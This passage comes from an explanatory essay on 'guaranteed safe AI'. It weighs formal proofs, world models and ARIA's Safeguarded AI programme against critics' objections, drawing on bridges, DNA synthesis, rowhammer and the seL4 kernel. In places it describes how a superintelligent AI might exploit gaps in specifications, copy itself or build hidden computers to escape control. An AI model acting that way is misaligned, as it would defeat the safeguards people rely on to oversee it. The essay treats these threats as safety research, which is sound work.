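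The formula works best for accidents, because an error rate measured in normal use is a poor guide to how often the model will be wrong during an attack. An attacker would look for a moment when the model is wrong, or make it wrong by holding an ice pack against the thermometer.

The second reply is that an AI that can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans must be able to predict the world, so accurate models must be possible. This is less convincing, because the AI needs to predict the results of only one plan that works, while a safety proof has to cover every plan the specification is meant to exclude. The AI's knowledge may also be in a form that people cannot audit.

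The third reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. This is right, and making the assumptions explicit is an advantage over testing. For example, a regulator could read the three assumptions about the tank and ask how often anyone cleans the thermometer.

### Mars landers and bridges

Critics of guaranteed safe AI object that proofs apply to symbols, not to the world. They point to the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a property checker, a tool that explores every state a design can reach, to look for errors in the computer system that helped guide the landing. The checker could rule out design errors for all permitted inputs, but not a defective transistor or a short circuit, and it did not cover the physical process of landing.

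About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. On these figures, eliminating every software error would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%. The critics add that no self-driving car comes with a proof that it will not crash, although such a proof would be worth a lot of money. They expect proofs to cover only simplified models of machines over short periods.

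Omohundro replies that engineers already make reliable claims about physical objects. Very few of the world's roughly five million bridges collapse. Their designers use equations, tables of material properties and rules about when the equations apply. He wants to express these rules in a language such as Lean, so that an AI's design for a bridge would come with a proof that it follows them. Dalrymple and colleagues note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and that better theory later helped to reduce the rate to under 0.4% per decade.

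This comparison is limited because design rules for bridges assume the designer wants the bridge to stand. A designer who wanted it to fall could look for a plan that follows every rule but exploits something the rules leave out. Omohundro accepts that current engineering practice would not withstand a powerful adversary. He wants proofs that cover every attack available to a specified class of adversaries. But people would have to describe that class correctly, and a machine more intelligent than they are might think of an attack they had left out.

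Omohundro also argues that physicists already have the rules they need. The Standard Model of particle physics, together with general relativity, accounts for every experiment under everyday conditions. But nobody can calculate the behaviour of a bridge from the equations for its particles. Engineers use separate approximations for steel, water and air, and they use experiments to find where each one stops working. A proof about a bridge would have to take those approximations as axioms.

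Other failures start after the design is finished. In 2024 a container ship lost power and hit a pier of the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, killing six people. A proof could show that a ship's backup power system is well designed, but a manager might remove it to save money, a shipyard might install it badly, or a crew might neglect it. Omohundro concedes that no proof can prevent physical failures. He thinks proofs, combined with trustworthy records of how each part was built and maintained, can limit how likely failures are and how much damage they do.

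### Harmful DNA

The critics' objection about complexity is strongest in biology. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of an AI system that verifies, for any given DNA sequence, that the risk of harmful uses stays below a set limit. This requires a model of how molecular structure relates to disease. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a cell of about two billion atoms. They chose an unusually simple cell to make the task manageable. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, nearly all more complicated, and a virus may affect the body for years.

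A simulation also needs data about its starting point. In 2024 scientists at Google published a map of a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole. The sample contained roughly 57,000 cells and 150 million connections, and the data took up 1.4 petabytes. A map of a whole brain in the same detail would take up more than a million petabytes. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that even perfect knowledge of physics would not be enough to tell whether a molecule is toxic, since that depends on facts about human cells that people have to measure.

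Omohundro agrees that nobody can yet tell in general which sequences are safe, so he proposes a simpler specification. The synthesiser would make a sequence only if a responsible body had approved it with a digital signature, a code that others can check but cannot forge. If someone opened the machine to bypass this rule, sensors would detect the tampering and erase the cryptographic keys it needs to operate. The proof would then cover the signatures and electronics rather than the biological effects of a sequence.

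This is a good answer for a synthesiser, but it gives up part of Tegmark and Omohundro's original scenario, in which the software that designs molecules also needs a proof that each design is safe for humans. The committee that signs the sequences now has to judge whether they are safe, and it can make mistakes. It might approve several harmless fragments that someone could join into a dangerous sequence. Researchers with a new and useful sequence would have to wait for approval, but Omohundro thinks the burden of proof should fall on whoever wants to make something.

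The same method doesn't work for every threat. Critics cite a chatbot that must never help to spread misinformation. No official could sign every answer in advance. An answer might end up in a political speech or a private email, so nobody knows whose beliefs the proof's model of the world should cover. A true statement can also mislead people when someone quotes it out of context.

Simulation isn't the only way to predict a physical system, as Omohundro points out. Take a weight of mass m on a frictionless spring of stiffness k. If the weight is at distance x from its resting point and moves at speed v, its energy is

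E = ½mv² + ½kx².

The energy never changes, and the first term can't be negative, so ½kx² is at most E. The weight therefore never gets further than √(2E/k) from its resting point. Calculating this limit requires only an upper limit on the weight's energy, not its exact starting position. Control engineers use similar arguments to show that machines stay within safe limits. Finding a suitable quantity is difficult for a complicated system, and nobody has one for a human body's response to a new virus.

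### Whether the proof describes the machine in the room

Even if the model and specification are correct, a buyer has to know that their machine matches the one described in the proof. The machine might have a manufacturing defect or a hidden circuit. Critics conclude that guarantees about physical machines would require thorough and repeated inspections, and that companies might refuse them. The problem is worse for a chatbot on the internet, because users can't tell which program is sending the answers.

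A regulator needs a good reason to believe that a proof is about the system on sale. Omohundro's solution is tamper-detecting hardware and a verifiable record of each component's history. Nora Ammann, another author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, now directs a British research programme on these methods. *Safeguarded AI*, her May 2026 plan for the programme, lists the problem as open. Tamper detection helps, but someone has to test whether a sensor detects all tampering, because that is a claim about the physical world.

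The rowhammer attack shows how a proof about a computer can fail even when nobody has altered the hardware. Memory chips store bits as electric charges in cells. If a program accesses the cells on both sides of a protected cell rapidly enough, it can disturb the protected cell's charge and change its bit without writing to it. One could validly prove from the circuit diagram that the program can't change that bit, but the real chip doesn't behave exactly as the diagram describes.

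On the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer no to the question "Are you saying we need provably safe AI?" They think it is probably impossible, even in principle, to prove that a superintelligent machine will be good, because people might be wrong about how the world works. They also accept that society should take justified risks. They oppose building superintelligence because they think that with current knowledge it would almost certainly kill everyone. They compare the situation to a car heading for a cliff, in which nobody would argue about whether the seatbelts meet a standard.

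Omohundro draws a different lesson from rowhammer. He wants engineers to model the electrical effect, work out which memory access patterns cause it, and have AI rewrite programs so that they provably avoid those patterns. This could stop an attack that people already understand, but it would not have protected anyone before people discovered rowhammer, because a model of memory chips would probably have left the effect out. A more intelligent attacker is likely to find other effects that current models omit.

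### Securing software, cryptography and hardware

In his replies to critics, Omohundro says he wants to protect infrastructure from attacks by AI, a narrower aim than proving that an AI will behave well. He wants software without security holes, cryptography that withstands mathematical attacks, and hardware that does not leak secrets through signals an attacker can measure. He also wants social systems that resist manipulation, which seems much harder to formalise. Secure chips could limit how much computing power an AI can use and whether it can copy itself.

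This aim is more realistic because engineers design computers to follow exact rules. It is much easier to prove that a program resists attack than to prove that it harms nothing else. Suppose a program sends ordinary requests to a database on another computer, and one unusual combination of them triggers an unknown bug there. To rule this out, a proof would need to describe every computer the program could reach, bugs included. A proof that the program itself withstands any input needs only its code and a model of the computer it runs on.

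Cryptography also relies on assumptions. A typical security proof shows that anyone who could break a code could also solve some mathematical problem, such as finding the prime factors of a very large number. Nobody has proved that these problems are hard, and a large enough quantum computer could factor such numbers quickly. Omohundro would state each assumption as an extra axiom, so that everyone could see which proofs depend on it. Some methods need no such assumption. A message is perfectly secret if the sender combines it with a random key of the same length and never reuses the key, but the two parties must first share that key in secret.

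Even if infrastructure were protected, an AI with access to robots might build its own unprotected computers somewhere hidden. Omohundro regards this as a potentially huge problem and expects the period before safe infrastructure is in place to be the most dangerous.

### The seL4 kernel

The best evidence that proofs can secure real software is seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system and controls which programs can use which parts of memory. (It is unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant.) Gerwin Klein and colleagues published their proof about seL4 in 2009. The microkernel had about 8,700 lines of C. The proof, written in Isabelle, had about 200,000 lines and took roughly 20 person-years.

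The proof shows that the C code does only what a formal specification of the kernel allows, whatever programs run on top of it. So the kernel never crashes and never writes outside its own memory by mistake. Later proofs showed that the specification provides the separation users want, such as preventing a program from changing data it has no permission to change.

The 2009 proof assumes that the compiler, the hardware and about 600 lines of low-level assembly code work correctly. Later work removed the assumption about the compiler for some processors by checking the machine code directly. The hardware assumption remains, so the proof does not cover rowhammer. It also does not rule out *timing channels*, in which one program learns another's secrets by measuring how long operations take. The proof covers only the kernel, so a banking program running on seL4 can still have faults, although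 seL4 can stop them from spreading to other programs.

Ammann reports that in HACMS, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, verified components including seL4 withstood sustained attacks by security testers on real systems, one of them a manned helicopter. These results give evidence about the proof's assumptions that the proof itself could not provide. They also suggest that a proof can be valuable without covering the whole physical world. The main obstacle to such proofs has been the work they require, which tends to grow quickly with the size of the system. If AI could do most of that work, it might become practical to verify larger systems.

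### AI-written code with proofs

Critics argued in 2024 that AI would mainly help find proofs, while writing models and specifications is harder. They said human-level AI might not solve this problem, since human experts had already spent decades on it, and that more advanced AI would arrive too late to make itself safe. Tegmark and Omohundro had raised a similar worry that turning an AI's knowledge into code might require human-level AI.

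The evidence so far supports the critics' optimism about proofs. The success rates that Tegmark quoted in his 2025 talk come from *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote. "Vericoding" means having a language model write verified code from a formal specification, whereas "vibe coding" starts from a description in ordinary language and produces code that may contain bugs. The benchmark has 12,504 specifications, of which 6,174 are new.

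| Language | Specifications | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 3,029 | 82% |
| Rust, with the verifier Verus | 2,334 | 44% |
| Lean | 7,141 | 27% |

In Dafny and Verus, a program called a solver fills in many proof steps automatically, whereas Lean requires a complete proof for its kernel to check. The higher scores in Dafny and Verus come with more software to trust, because an error in the solver could let a bad proof through.

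Bursuc and colleagues also report that the best success rate on the easier task of verifying existing Dafny programs rose from 68% to 96% in a year. All these results date from September 2025, and AI models have improved since then, so current systems would probably score higher.

But the benchmark supplies the specifications. Adding a description of the task in ordinary language made no significant difference to the results, perhaps because the formal specification already contained everything needed. In most real projects, people start with only a description in ordinary language. *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026) identifies the shortage of engineers trained in formal specification as a barrier to using tools such as Dafny, even though the tools are mature enough for encryption software. Even if AI drafts the specification, someone still has to notice if it allows a tank of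 lukewarm water that the household doesn't want.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas described here is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. David Dalrymple, first author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, designed the programme. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could manage physical systems, such as power grids, under mathematical safety guarantees. Dalrymple hoped this would build support for a "gatekeeper" rule, under which powerful AI could act on the world only through a system that verifies its outputs.

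The programme has since dropped its plan to spend £18 million training specialised AI for modelling and proof. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an ARIA interview from November 2025, Dalrymple says he cancelled it shortly before applications closed because general AI models were improving faster than he had expected. He thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities. The money went to software tools for writing, storing and checking models and proofs.

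The agency then dropped a planned funding call for physical applications and made cybersecurity its first priority. The programme's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, explains that rapid progress had disproved the assumption that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper is now less likely. A rule that all powerful AI must pass through one verified gatekeeper is of little use if people can run such AI on their own computers. Verified defences still help because they do not depend on the attacker's cooperation.

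Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which now use the internet for connections that once ran over dedicated wires. This is close to Omohundro's narrower aim and to what seL4 has already achieved.

The programme's existing projects on the physical world continue, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains whose team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry before building its models. Ammann hopes to move from software to hardware and later to energy, transport and medical devices. She expects that as AI takes over the proving, trust will depend mainly on specifications and assumptions, so part of the programme is developing ways for people to examine them. Another part studies how the people affected by a system should decide which risks are acceptable.

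In mid-2026 ARIA invited proposals for the most ambitious security-critical systems that can be verified today. One group of teams will build and verify components, and another will attack them. Even if the proofs contain no errors, the attackers can look for anything the models and specifications left out.
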